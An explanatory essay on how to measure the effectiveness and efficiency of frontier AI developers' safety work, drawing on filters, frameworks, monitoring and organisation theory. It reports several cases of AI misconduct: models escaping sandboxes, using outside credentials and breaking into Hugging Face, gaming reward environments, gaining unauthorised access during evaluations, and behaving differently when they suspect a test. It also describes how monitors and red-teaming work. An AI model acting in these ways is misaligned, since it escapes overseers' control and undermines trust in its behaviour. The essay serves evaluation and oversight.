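# Measuring the effectiveness and the efficiency of AI developers' safety work

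## What AI developers' safety work consists of and how it can be measured

Frontier AI developers are the small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can write software, answer expert questions in science and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The developers put some of their money, staff and computing power into safety work, which means activities intended mainly to limit harm from their models. Evaluators can assess the effectiveness of this work (whether the results are good enough by some standard) or its efficiency (how much it achieves for the resources used).

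### The main kinds of safety work

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI organizes its safety work by the stage a model has reached. During research, the company keeps models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). Once its own staff use a model, OpenAI tests the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and monitors it closely. Once customers use the model, the company must also guard against misuse.

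Developers test a model for dangerous abilities early, because they use the results to decide what protection it needs. They give the model expert-level questions, ask specialists to attack it to find weaknesses (red-teaming), and occasionally run trials with human subjects. In several such trials, Anthropic gave people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only basic internet resources, while the other participants also had Claude, Anthropic's model, without its safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed rubric, and the difference between the two groups' grades estimates how much the model helps.

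Safeguards against misuse are meant to stop people from using a model to do harm. They include filters on requests and answers, account bans and identity checks. Anthropic offers one underlying model in two versions, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The widely available version, Fable 5.2, blocks high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research tasks. Organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards, through a verification programme.

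Alignment research works on the model's own behaviour rather than on barriers around it. Before releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic tested it in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of them solvable only by escaping. According to Help Net Security, the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. That looks like a large improvement, but the new models also voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

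Monitoring means watching models while they train and work. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes OpenAI's layered monitoring system. Probes look for patterns in a model's internal activity, reviewer models examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript and decide whether a human should step in. OpenAI tested the system on a recording of a July 2026 incident in which its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. This was a fairly easy test because the designers already knew about the attack, but OpenAI also reports that the system flagged a live breach in September within 15 minutes.

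Information security mainly protects the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can remove the model's safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review by over 100 experts, found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. However, it cites research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

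Finally, developers have to decide whether to train a model, release it or hold it back. Some have internal panels for this. Developers sometimes decide to wait. HuffPost Greece reported in *Anthropic* that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 and was moving dozens of employees from model development to cybersecurity, monitoring and safeguards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the delay a precaution and said no incident had prompted it.

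### Frontier safety frameworks and system cards

Developers publish two kinds of document about their safety work. One is the frontier safety framework, a company's policy on how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. It usually centres on if-then commitments. If a model reaches a capability threshold, for example by giving novices meaningful help in making a biological weapon, the company will tighten security, restrict access or monitor use in real time. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "High" and a "Critical" level, and at "Critical" the company commits to halting further development until its safeguards meet a specified standard. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Most concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on cyberattacks and on models that act autonomously.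 Companies also revise their frameworks, sometimes under pressure. In August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after its model Astra had come close to the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks.

A system card (or model card) is the safety report that a developer issues with a particular model. It gives the results of the developer's pre-release tests and basic facts about the model's training and limitations. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that adoption is uneven and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (SecureBio, 2026) points out that model cards describe how safeguards performed at launch but not what happened to them afterwards.

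How well do the frameworks work? Bengio and colleagues call their effectiveness uncertain, and give several reasons:

- Outsiders have done little to check whether companies comply, because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and no standardised external audits exist.
- The practical effect depends on how fully a company carries out its commitments, and a study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had fulfilled them unevenly.
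- The frameworks cover only some risks, and they do not fully match international standards for risk management.
- Unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, they typically contain no explicit numerical limit on risk.

Given time, auditors could carry out the missing checks. But they could not make up for the missing limit on remaining risk, because they would have no figure to compare that risk with, even if a developer complied perfectly with its framework.

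### One safeguard, from spending to harm

A company spends resources on safety (inputs) and uses them to do safety work (activities), and some amount of harm or risk remains afterwards (the safety outcome). Measures exist for all three, but they get worse from inputs to outcomes, and outcomes are what people care about. A filter on requests about biological weapons shows why the measures get worse.

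Anthropic has run such a filter since mid-2025. Amodei explains in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the company's measurements at the time suggested its models might already be giving substantial help in several relevant areas, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". Users can jailbreak any model, or trick it into ignoring its safety training, so Anthropic wanted another defence that did not depend on the model's refusals.

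The filter's running cost is comparatively easy to find out. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing cost of the original version at 23.7% and that of its successor at about 1%. Amodei says that in some models the filters account for nearly 5% of the total cost of answering users. These figures need not conflict, since the 1% refers to the newer system on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, and Amodei does not name the models he means. Even the simplest quantity in the chain depends on the version and the model. For comparison, Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power.

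The filter also inconveniences users when it blocks a harmless question. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that, in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, the original filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about four extra refusals per thousand conversations. Anthropic reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for the filter's successor over one month of real traffic.

The next link is the filter that Anthropic built with the money. It is a classifier, a program that sorts text into allowed and forbidden. Anthropic wrote a list of rules in ordinary language (help with college chemistry homework is fine, help with making chemical weapons is not), generated artificial examples from the rules and trained the classifier on them. In the newer version, a probe that needs little compute monitors the model's internal activity during every exchange. It passes suspicious exchanges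 to a more powerful classifier, which examines the question and the answer together. Because a suspicious exchange gets a closer look instead of an immediate refusal, the system can tolerate many false alarms from the probe.

An outsider can verify that a filter exists by trying it, but it is harder to verify that the company applies it everywhere. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its biological-weapons filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. The gap lasted 11 months, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Throughout that period, the company would have received full marks on a checklist of the safeguards it had built.

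In Anthropic's tests, the original version of the filter reduced the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. For the successor, Anthropic reports over 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts, which turned up a single high-risk vulnerability, or 0.005 per thousand queries. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, a method of attack that works across many different questions. These are good results, but they depend on who the attackers were and what was counted. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper on the newer system, counts as red-teaming only the queries of users whose refusal rate was above 5%, and a different cut-off would have given a different rate. Bengio and colleagues warn more generally that red-teaming that finds no risk does not show that the risk is low, particularly where the testers had limited access or resources.

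Figures from ordinary use are even more ambiguous. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on its Fable 5 model by about 85% to reduce false alarms. With Fable 5.2 the number fell by about another 40% compared with Fable 5.1. The company says that the safeguards are as robust as before, which may well be true, but the number of blocks would fall whether the filter had become more accurate or more lax. Telling these apart requires a fixed set of questions with known answers. SecureBio now regularly tests models on such a set, which consists of 542 biology prompts that experts wrote and sorted by risk. It scores separately how many hazardous prompts a model refuses and how many benign ones it answers. In early November 2026, one Anthropic model's score for benign prompts rose from about 37% to 57%, a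 change that a report written at launch could not have included.

All of this concerns text, but the filter's purpose is to prevent deaths. To know how many it has prevented, one would have to compare the world as it is with one in which the same people had the same models and no filter, which nobody can observe. The obvious experiment would be for a developer to switch off the filter for a random half of its users and count the attacks, but that would be unethical.

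Real cases are of limited help in measuring how much harm safety work prevents. In September 2026 Anthropic said that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", as CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. To measure the effect of the block, one would need to know what those scientists would have done next, with or without Claude, and the fact that their work could have supported weapons development doesn't settle that. Amodei thinks the best objection to worrying about such attacks is the gap between what a model makes possible and what people try to do, though he considers that gap flimsy protection.

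Researchers therefore rely on forecasts. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza, and fell to 0.4% if countermeasures were also in place. The drop from 1.25% to 0.4% is the closest available estimate of harm prevented, but it can't be credited to the filter alone. The countermeasures included protection against jailbreaks and a legal duty on companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and orders. Ten years without such an epidemic would do little to show whether the experts were right or the safeguards worked, because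 the chance of that is about 88% at a yearly risk of 1.25% and about 96% at 0.4%.

Experiments can at least test one assumption behind the forecasts, that a model without a filter would be of much use to an amateur. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site, which gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks of the sort needed to reconstruct a virus. In the group with AI models from mid-2025, some of which ran without their biosecurity safeguards, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group with only the internet. The median forecaster had expected 27% for the group with AI. After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

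On that evidence, a filter on those models may have prevented little, at least among amateurs doing laboratory work. But if the groups were about equal in size, the percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other, too few to rule out a modest effect. The trial also provides no evidence about trained biologists or the more capable models that came later.

According to Anthropic's own figures, the newer version of its filter costs a fraction as much to run as the old one, blocks fewer harmless questions and is harder to break. The company therefore gets more for its money, but this doesn't settle whether the remaining risk is low enough. One person may welcome a yearly risk of 0.4%, about one chance in 250, as almost a return to the baseline, while another finds the same chance of 100,000 deaths intolerable. Further tests of the filter would not resolve their disagreement.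 A developer that knows it spends its safety budget well still needs someone to set a standard of acceptable risk before it can know whether the result is safe enough.

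## How organisation theory separates efficiency from effectiveness

Organisation theory is the study of how companies, public agencies and other organisations work, and why some survive. Since the 1930s its writers have distinguished using resources well from getting a good enough result, and have disagreed about who decides what is good enough. They wrote about telephone companies, welfare offices and sewage grants, but they faced the same difficulties as anyone judging an AI developer's safety work.

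### Four versions of the distinction

*The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) draws the distinction most clearly. It treats efficiency as an internal standard, which managers can assess from their own records by comparing the resources they used with the output they produced. Effectiveness is an external standard, based on how well the organisation meets the demands of the groups that have a stake in what it does. According to a reader's transcription of page 11 on Douban, a Chinese book site, the acceptability of an organisation "is ultimately judged by those outside the organization", while efficiency is "relatively value free".

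Pfeffer and Salancik cared about the outside view because they wanted to explain why organisations survive. An organisation needs money, staff, customers and legal permission, and it can't supply all of these itself. If the people who control them withdraw their support, efficiency won't save it. A factory might make typewriters more cheaply than ever and still close because people no longer want them.

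Forty years earlier, Barnard (1938), in *The functions of the executive*, had used the same two words but meant something quite different by efficiency. Chester Barnard, who ran the telephone company New Jersey Bell, observed that people join an organisation for their own motives and stop contributing when they give up more than they get. He called an organisation effective if it attains its purpose and the purpose suits the circumstances, and efficient if its members get enough out of it to carry on. Mano (1994), in *The Differences between Barnard's and Simon's Concepts of Organization Equilibrium*, quotes his definition of efficiency as a cooperative system's "capacity to maintain itself by the individual satisfaction it affords". Barnard would not have called a safety team efficient if its best researchers kept resigning because managers overruled them, even if it ran its tests very cheaply.

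Herbert Simon took a good deal from Barnard, but in *Administrative Behavior* (1947) he tied efficiency to cost. He argued that an administrator should choose the option that achieves more of the organisation's objectives when costs are equal, and the cheaper option when achievements are equal. This rule gives no answer when one option both achieves more and costs more, as a longer safety review may, unless someone has decided what the extra achievement is worth.

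According to Mano, Simon misread Barnard. Simon kept the idea that members compare what they contribute with what they receive, but he dropped Barnard's interest in how an organisation creates a surplus to reward them and in the moral judgements executives have to make. Simon's meaning of "efficiency" is still the one that matters for a safety budget. Barnard's is closer to what Pfeffer and Salancik call effectiveness, with the organisation's own members among the judges.

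Wildavsky's (1967) essay on the politics of efficiency, in *PPBS*, described a "pure efficiency" much like Simon's. A technician takes an objective that someone else has chosen and either attains it at the lowest cost or attains as much of it as a fixed budget allows.

The management writer Peter Drucker's slogan is that efficiency is doing things right and effectiveness is doing the right things. It is useful against people who refine a process that nobody needs. But it leaves open which things are right and who gets to decide, and theorists disagree on these questions.

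### Whose standard counts

An obvious way to measure an organisation's effectiveness is to judge it by its own goals. This is easy with an AI developer, because an evaluator can check its conduct against its frontier safety framework. Gaertner and Ramnarayan, in *Organizational Effectiveness*, see some merit in this approach, since a seriously chosen goal shows how an organisation has settled its conflicting priorities. But they caution that goals change as circumstances and internal politics change. OpenAI's revision of its framework is a recent example. They also warn that some goals are meant only to impress outsiders, and that people invent others afterwards to justify what they have already done.

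Yuchtman and Seashore (1967) raised a deeper objection. They argued that goals belong to people, either members of the organisation or those observing it, and not to the organisation itself. "Anthropic's goal" would then be shorthand for what its founders, directors, researchers and investors want, and these people want different things. Yuchtman and Seashore thought that a stable consensus about an organisation's goals was impossible even in principle. They also thought that judging an organisation by its function in society would not help, because the values behind such a judgement also come from outside the organisation.

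Yuchtman and Seashore proposed judging an organisation's effectiveness by its bargaining position, meaning how well it competes for scarce resources over time. Since there are many kinds of resource and many competitors, they wanted an open-ended set of criteria rather than a single score. For an AI developer, the resources might include capital, computer chips and skilled researchers.

This avoids having to pick a goal, but it doesn't measure safety. A developer could raise more money than any rival and hire the best people while its models became steadily more dangerous, and on this definition it would be highly effective. The objection to goals is also weaker when the goal is a published commitment rather than a vague mission. People with authority over a company can bind it to a rule, such as halting development at a certain threshold, and an outsider can check whether the company followed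 the rule without assuming that the company has wishes of its own. This check doesn't show whether the rule was strict enough.

A third group of writers based the definition on the fact that different people want different things. The sociologist Charles Perrow, whom Gaertner and Ramnarayan quote, thought that researchers should ask "effectiveness for whom?" Sandefur (1981), in *Efficiency in Social Service Organizations*, distinguished an organisation's suppliers, its owners or board, its managers, its ordinary employees, its clients, and the people who have no dealings with it but feel its effects. Each of these constituencies counts its own costs and benefits. Taxpayers, for instance, see the cost of a welfare department more readily than any benefit to themselves, so Sandefur was not surprised that most of them thought such departments inefficient and ineffective.

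In *The Measurement of Organizational Effectiveness*, Campbell, Bownas and colleagues (1974) reviewed the research for the US Navy and catalogued 26 kinds of measures of effectiveness, including profit, morale, staff turnover and accidents. Efficiency was one of the 26. They concluded that there is "no one thing" identifiable as organisational effectiveness, and that looking for it would waste a lot of effort.

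The constituency view describes real disagreements better than its rivals do, but it yields several verdicts and no rule for combining them. Sandefur argued that, in practice, the concerns of more powerful groups have more influence on what an organisation pursues, and he expected the clients of many social services to have little say. The same could easily happen with AI. Someone who has never used a chatbot and owns no shares in its developer might still die in an epidemic that the chatbot helped to start, yet couldn't put pressure on the developer by cancelling a subscription or selling shares. Sandefur advised evaluators to choose a perspective openly and then measure costs and benefits from it, which at least lets readers see whose interests the evaluator left out.

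Gaertner and Ramnarayan define an effective organisation as one that can give an account of itself and its activities that its constituencies find acceptable. Effectiveness, they write, is "negotiated rather than produced". Their example is a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) programme that gave towns money to build sewage treatment plants. For years it took up more than 70% of the agency's funding. The 1982 budget cut it drastically, although it had apparently run well for over a decade and the researchers found little sign that it had changed the way it worked. They concluded that effectiveness lies in an organisation's relations with its constituencies, which can change even when the work does not.

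This definition rewards persuasion. A developer with weak tests and a convincing safety report would count as effective as long as its readers believed the report. Pfeffer and Salancik saw this problem in their own theory, writing that an organisation can "manipulate, influence, and create acceptability for itself". A constituency can also accept an account in good faith because it lacks a crucial fact. For example, outsiders who approved of Anthropic's biological-weapons filters could not consider the contractor gap in them until Anthropic disclosed it.

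Sandefur describes how, around 1970, civil rights groups pressed the US government to move affirmative action in federal jobs from the Civil Service Commission to another agency. The commission responded by starting its own programme. But the officials in control believed in hiring on merit alone and ran it accordingly, and Sandefur reports that affirmative action as designed never took place between 1972 and 1976.

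Gaertner and Ramnarayan partly answer this by asking evaluators to compare an organisation's accounts with the work behind them, and what it tells outsiders with what it tells its own staff. They note that the figures an agency reports externally are often not the ones it uses to manage its work. This is good advice for anyone reading a system card, but an evaluator who checks an account against the facts is no longer asking only whether people accept it. The theory better explains why organisations win or lose support. The budget cut showed that the sewage programme had lost its backing in Washington, but it did not show whether the plants were cleaning the water.

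### Is efficiency value free?

Efficiency seems safer to measure than effectiveness, which depends heavily on who is judging. Simon encouraged this view by separating factual premises, about what is, from value premises, about what ought to be, as Simonsen explains in *Simon, Administrative Behavior*. A legislature or a company's board supplies the values, and the administrator works out the most efficient way to serve them. Under this division, efficiency is entirely a factual question.

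The word probably owes some of its neutral reputation to engineers. Callender and Johnston, in *Searching for the Meaning of Efficiency in Contemporary Management Praxis*, report that a century ago, when many managers were professional engineers, its meaning in management was relatively unambiguous. The efficiency of an engine is the useful energy that comes out divided by the energy that goes in, and both are in the same unit. An organisation usually produces several things that have no unit in common, so someone has to decide how much each of them counts. In symbols:

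efficiency = (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + …) / cost

Here y₁ and y₂ are the amounts of each output, and w₁ and w₂ are their weights. A person chooses the weights by judging how much each output matters, for example that one matters three times as much as another. Leaving an output off the list gives it a weight of zero. The cost also needs weights if it includes staff time, money and inconvenience to users.

The EPA's sewage programme shows how much a productivity figure can depend on which outputs are counted and how they are weighted. The agency reported an index to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, calculated by dividing a weighted sum of the programme's outputs by the staff years it used. Critics inside the agency had complained that the programme concentrated on paying out money and paid too little attention to whether towns spent it well, so the agency changed both the list of outputs and the weights.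 Measured productivity rose by 12% under the new formula, but would have fallen by about 30% under the old one.

The programme's priorities really had changed, so it was reasonable for the index to change too. Gaertner and Ramnarayan do not accuse the agency of cheating, though it was "far from indifferent" to how the figures looked. But an honest official could have reported either a rise or a sharp fall for the same year's work, depending on what the official decided the programme was for.

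Pfeffer and Salancik's wording holds up better against this than Simon's. They called efficiency only "relatively" value free, and independent of the particular criteria by which people assess inputs and outputs. This can be read as a claim about the concept, that anyone can put their own criteria into the ratio and the answer is then a matter of fact. That claim seems right, but it doesn't justify reporting an efficiency figure as if it involved no choice of criteria.

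The weights hardly matter when a new method produces at least as much of every output as the old one, uses no more of any resource, and does better on at least one count. Everyone who values the outputs and would rather save the resources should then call the new method more efficient. Anthropic's newer filter comes close to this, since by the company's own figures it beat the old one on cost, refusals and robustness. But the conclusion covers only what was measured, and something else may have got worse.

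Mintzberg (1982), in *A Note on that Dirty Word "Efficiency"*, argued that efficiency in practice always means measurable efficiency. Costs are typically easier to measure than benefits, so a drive for efficiency tends to turn into cost-cutting. Economic costs are easier to measure than social ones, so the social costs grow while managers treat them as somebody else's problem. Economic benefits are also easier to measure than social benefits, which pushes the organisation towards whatever makes money.

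Mintzberg's evidence is informal. In a later blog post, *What could possibly be wrong with "efficiency"?* (2014), he asked readers what comes to mind when they hear that a restaurant is efficient. Most people think of fast service and few think of the food. An efficient house makes them think of energy bills, though hardly anyone buys a house for those. These examples illustrate habits of thought, so a defender of Simon could answer that a careful analyst would include the food. Mintzberg doubts that good intentions are enough. He warns that whatever criteria managers add to a scorecard, the ones that are easiest to measure will still be favoured.

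Safety work at AI companies fits his description unusually well, because the cost of a filter is much easier to measure than the harm it prevents.

Barnard had a more basic disagreement with Simon. He held that there is "no common measure" for the physical, economic, social and other benefits an organisation deals in, and that executives have to weigh them by a sense of proportion. Mano explains that Barnard also denied that managers could leave the moral side of a decision to someone else. A manager answers to several codes at once, including personal, legal and technical responsibility, and these can conflict. A safety reviewer with too little time is in this position. Even if the board gives an instruction to review each model at the lowest cost, the reviewer still has to decide which test to drop.

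### A safety team halves its review time

Suppose a company's ten-person safety team used to spend eight weeks reviewing each new model and now spends four. Each review takes 40 person-weeks instead of 80, and the company announces that the team is twice as efficient.

The announcement is correct if output means completed reviews. But a company reviews models for a further purpose. Suppose that purpose is to find serious faults, and that each model has ten. Two are grave, such as a way to get real help with a biological weapon, and eight are lesser. The old review found both grave faults and six of the lesser ones. To save time, the team dropped a slow round of testing by outside experts, and the new review finds five lesser faults and neither of the grave ones. The table shows the team's output for 100 person-weeks of work under three definitions of output.

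| What counts as output | Old review | New review | Change in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed reviews | 1.25 | 2.5 | +100% |
| Faults found, all counted equally | 10 | 12.5 | +25% |
| Faults found, with a grave one counted as five lesser ones | 20 | 12.5 | −37.5% |

The people, hours and faults are the same in every row. If a grave fault counts for more than two lesser ones, the new review is less efficient than the old one, and many people would give a grave fault far more weight than that.

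The company may not notice. It knows exactly how many hours the review takes, but it can't know about the faults that both reviews missed, and it will learn about those that only the new review misses when somebody runs into them. Meanwhile, the number of faults in each report has dropped from eight to five, which a manager could take as a sign that the models are getting safer. To find out, the team could run both reviews on each of the next few models and compare the results. That would use up some of the time saved, but Raisbeck (1979), in *How the Choice of Measures of Effectiveness Constrains Operational Analysis*, would probably have approved. Looking back on his work as an analyst, he concluded that he and many others had more often spent too little effort on choosing their measures than too much, and that it is usually worth taking effort from the rest of the analysis to choose them.

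Comparing the team with its own past is a weak test. Thompson, Zald and Scott observe that organisations judge their units by past efficiency when, among other conditions, the technology is perfected. Model review is far from perfected. Each new model can do things its predecessor couldn't, so a review that was thorough last year may not be thorough now, even if it finds just as many faults.

The halving might instead have come from better software doing the routine work. If the team still finds the same eight faults, efficiency has doubled, whatever weight each fault is given. The review still misses two lesser faults per model, as before, and whether that is good enough depends on who is judging.

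Users would want to know how often the released models fail or harm them, compared with models that went through the longer review. They would care about hours per review only as a possible warning. They also benefit from getting a useful model a month earlier, so some would accept a slightly worse review, though someone who relies on the model for medical questions might not.

For investors, saving 40 person-weeks is probably worth little compared with an earlier release. They would need an estimate of how much the shorter review raises the chance of a lawsuit, a forced withdrawal or a scandal. Sandefur assumed that an interest group takes account of harm to others only if those others can penalise it. If he was right, investors will count the damage from a serious fault only to the extent that courts, customers or regulators can make the company bear it. A well-informed, rational investor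 could therefore be satisfied with a review that leaves the public in more danger.

To judge whether the review is effective, a regulator would need the list of tests before and after the change, the results of both, and the reasons for dropping the outside experts. The company's announcement covers only the time saved. The regulator would also need to know whether the law or the company's own framework required that round of testing. Even with a complete record, it could not call the review effective without deciding how many faults, and of what kind, are acceptable in a model that goes on sale.

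The team knows most about the tests, but it may not know whether the missing round used to catch faults that nothing else catches, which only a comparison will reveal. It may also not know what managers do with its reports. This matters because a review can find every fault in a model and still prevent no harm if the company releases the model unchanged. The table also leaves out the team members' own interests. If the four weeks are 70-hour weeks, the team has become less efficient in Barnard's sense, and the company may not notice until reviewers resign.

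## Safety work and the safety it produces

A review can find every fault in a model and still prevent no harm. This is an extreme case of a problem that safety researchers know from mines, oil rigs and building sites. *Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) distinguishes the activities an organisation carries out mainly to manage safety (safety work) from the prevention of injury (the safety of work), and both from operational work, which directly achieves the organisation's main objectives. For an AI developer, operational work is building and selling models. The safety of work corresponds to the safety outcome, except that most of the people at risk are outsiders rather than employees.

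Rae and Provan argue that safety work is primarily a performance. Injury prevention is extremely difficult to measure, so organisations offer evidence of safety work instead. An organisation that did no safety work couldn't convince its stakeholders that it was doing enough, and they would stop it from pursuing its core business. Safety work can therefore make an organisation effective, in Pfeffer and Salancik's sense, even if it protects nobody.

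Provan and Rae (2020), in *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, told Australian workplace inspectors that four things directly affect safety: the environment, the people nearby, the way someone does the task, and the tools. Other activities can improve safety only by changing one or more of these. A site induction, for example, can prevent an injury only if it changes what a new worker knows and that knowledge changes what the worker does. An AI developer's threat assessment also works indirectly. A manager has to read it, decide to strengthen a filter and give engineers time to do so, and the stronger filter then has to stop someone who would otherwise have caused harm.

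### Four kinds of safety work

Rae and Provan divide safety work into social, demonstrated, administrative and physical kinds.

Social safety work affirms within the organisation that safety matters. Rae's example is the "safety moment", a short statement about safety at the start of a meeting. He said he had never met anyone who seriously believed it makes people safer, but it gives them five minutes in which safety comes first, before they make decisions that compromise it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* partly serves this purpose, since it sets goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy that people in many departments will have to work on together.

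The roadmap is also public, so it counts as demonstrated safety work, which is work that shows outsiders that the organisation is safe. A purer example is Anthropic's list of voluntary commitments, which names the outside bodies that have tested its models, including the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluation organisation METR. The list informs the public that these tests took place, though the tests themselves may uncover real faults.

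Administrative safety work consists of making rules and following them. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic froze changes for about a month to its reinforcement-learning environments, the tasks on which its models learn by trial and error. It required every repaired environment to pass a new certification before it returned to training.

Physical safety work changes the conditions of hazardous work, for example by putting a guard on a saw. An AI developer mostly does this in software. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic describes setting its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and reducing the number of accounts with standing access to model weights. These changes directly limit what a model or a thief can do, regardless of what anyone later writes about them.

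One objection is that these four kinds assume a view of what safety is. They cover affirming it, proving it, administering it and building it into the surroundings, but they have no obvious place for helping people to judge risks well, or for asking who ought to bear them. A researcher who talks colleagues out of a dangerous project hasn't changed any equipment or followed a procedure. The conversation would probably count as social safety work, like the safety moment, though it might prevent more harm than any filter. In *What Is the Role of a Safety Professional?*, Provan told Safety Labs by Slice about a senior safety manager who considered 20 weekly conversations the most valuable part of the job. The manager's employer couldn't see these conversations, but noticed when a report was a day late.

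The two men's own view of safety also blurs the scheme's line between demonstrated safety work and the outcome. Provan told the inspectors that safety is not a standard to achieve but "a point of consensus amongst stakeholders". If so, persuading stakeholders is part of producing safety. Defining safety as the prevention of injury keeps the two separate, and it suits AI better because many of the people a model could harm have no part in the consensus. The objection is a good reason to say which outcome one means, but any such outcome will still differ from the activities meant to produce it.

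### A study of safety professionals at work

When cost pressures forced Provan to plan a restructuring that would remove more than half of his safety team, he became interested in what such a team contributed. For *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019), the researchers interviewed 12 mid-level and senior safety professionals every month for six months about their tasks, and an embedded researcher spent more than 240 hours observing work in the field. They sorted the tasks into the four kinds.

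Most of the work was administrative, demonstrated or social. The researchers report that the safety professionals did no work aimed at reducing risks to workers. They had difficulty doing physical safety work within their organisations, and they often couldn't state an objective for a task. When their advice conflicted with line managers' objectives, those objectives took priority. The safety professionals also made little use of safety science.

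The study covered only 12 people and did not measure whether their work made anyone safer. It also started from the four kinds of safety work, so it could not test whether these were the right ones. People other than safety professionals also make work safe. An engineer who designs a better machine, for example, may never appear in a safety department's records. The findings probably apply best to the people at AI developers who write frameworks and reports. Others on the safety staff build filters or train models to behave differently, which is much closer to physical safety work than what the 12 professionals usually did.

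The lack of evidence extends beyond one occupation. In *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, Rae, Provan, Aboelssaad and colleagues (2020) argue that safety science has no empirical basis for preferring one way of managing safety over another. Their examples include the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated use. Regulators rely on safety cases in aviation, rail and nuclear power, yet Rae and colleagues found little or no research on whether safety cases make systems safer. A method that an AI developer borrows from these industries may have been used for a long time without evidence that it works.

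### What a compliance audit can miss

An organisation may fail to carry out its safety policy, or it may carry the policy out fully and still achieve little. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call the first problem policy–practice decoupling and the second means–ends decoupling. They consider the second more common and more consequential, and argue that researchers' focus on the first has obscured it.

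Anthropic's contractor gap was a case of policy–practice decoupling. The company's rule called for filters, but for 11 months it did not apply them to one group of users. An auditor could have found this by comparing the rule with the system's logs. Such gaps don't always come from bad faith. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews and found that companies under identical pressure departed from their policies in different ways and for different reasons. Some of the gaps were intentional, and others emerged without being planned.

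A compliance audit can't detect means–ends decoupling, because no rule has been breached. Provan cites the Moura coal mine in Queensland, which passed a series of audits before a disaster in the 1990s. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins concluded that an experienced person with a blank sheet of paper could have talked to a few people on the site and worked out within half a day what needed to be done.

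Anthropic's review of its training environments shows how this can happen at an AI developer. Automated monitors flag environments in which a model can earn rewards by cheating, and a human decides how to handle each flag. Reviewers dismissed some flags as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. An auditor checking the procedure could still have found that every flag had been reviewed and decided on. Similarly, when Anthropic moved staff to security work in the spring of 2026, it set strict criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its old job, and most teams had met them by early summer. The company now says the work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during third-party evaluations, after someone mistakenly left internet access open.

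Making rules stricter may not help. In a 2014 paper on sustainability standards, Frank Wijen argued that there is a trade-off between getting companies to comply with a standard and achieving its goals (discussed in Haack and Schoeneborn, 2014, *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*). Uniform rules and strong incentives get companies to comply but leave less room to adapt to complicated circumstances. A fixed list of tests for every new AI model would be easy to audit, but a tester who has to finish the list has less time to follow up something odd. Bromley and Powell add that when organisations monitor activities whose results are unclear, their internal structures grow more complex, and they perpetually reform themselves and often divert resources from their core goals.

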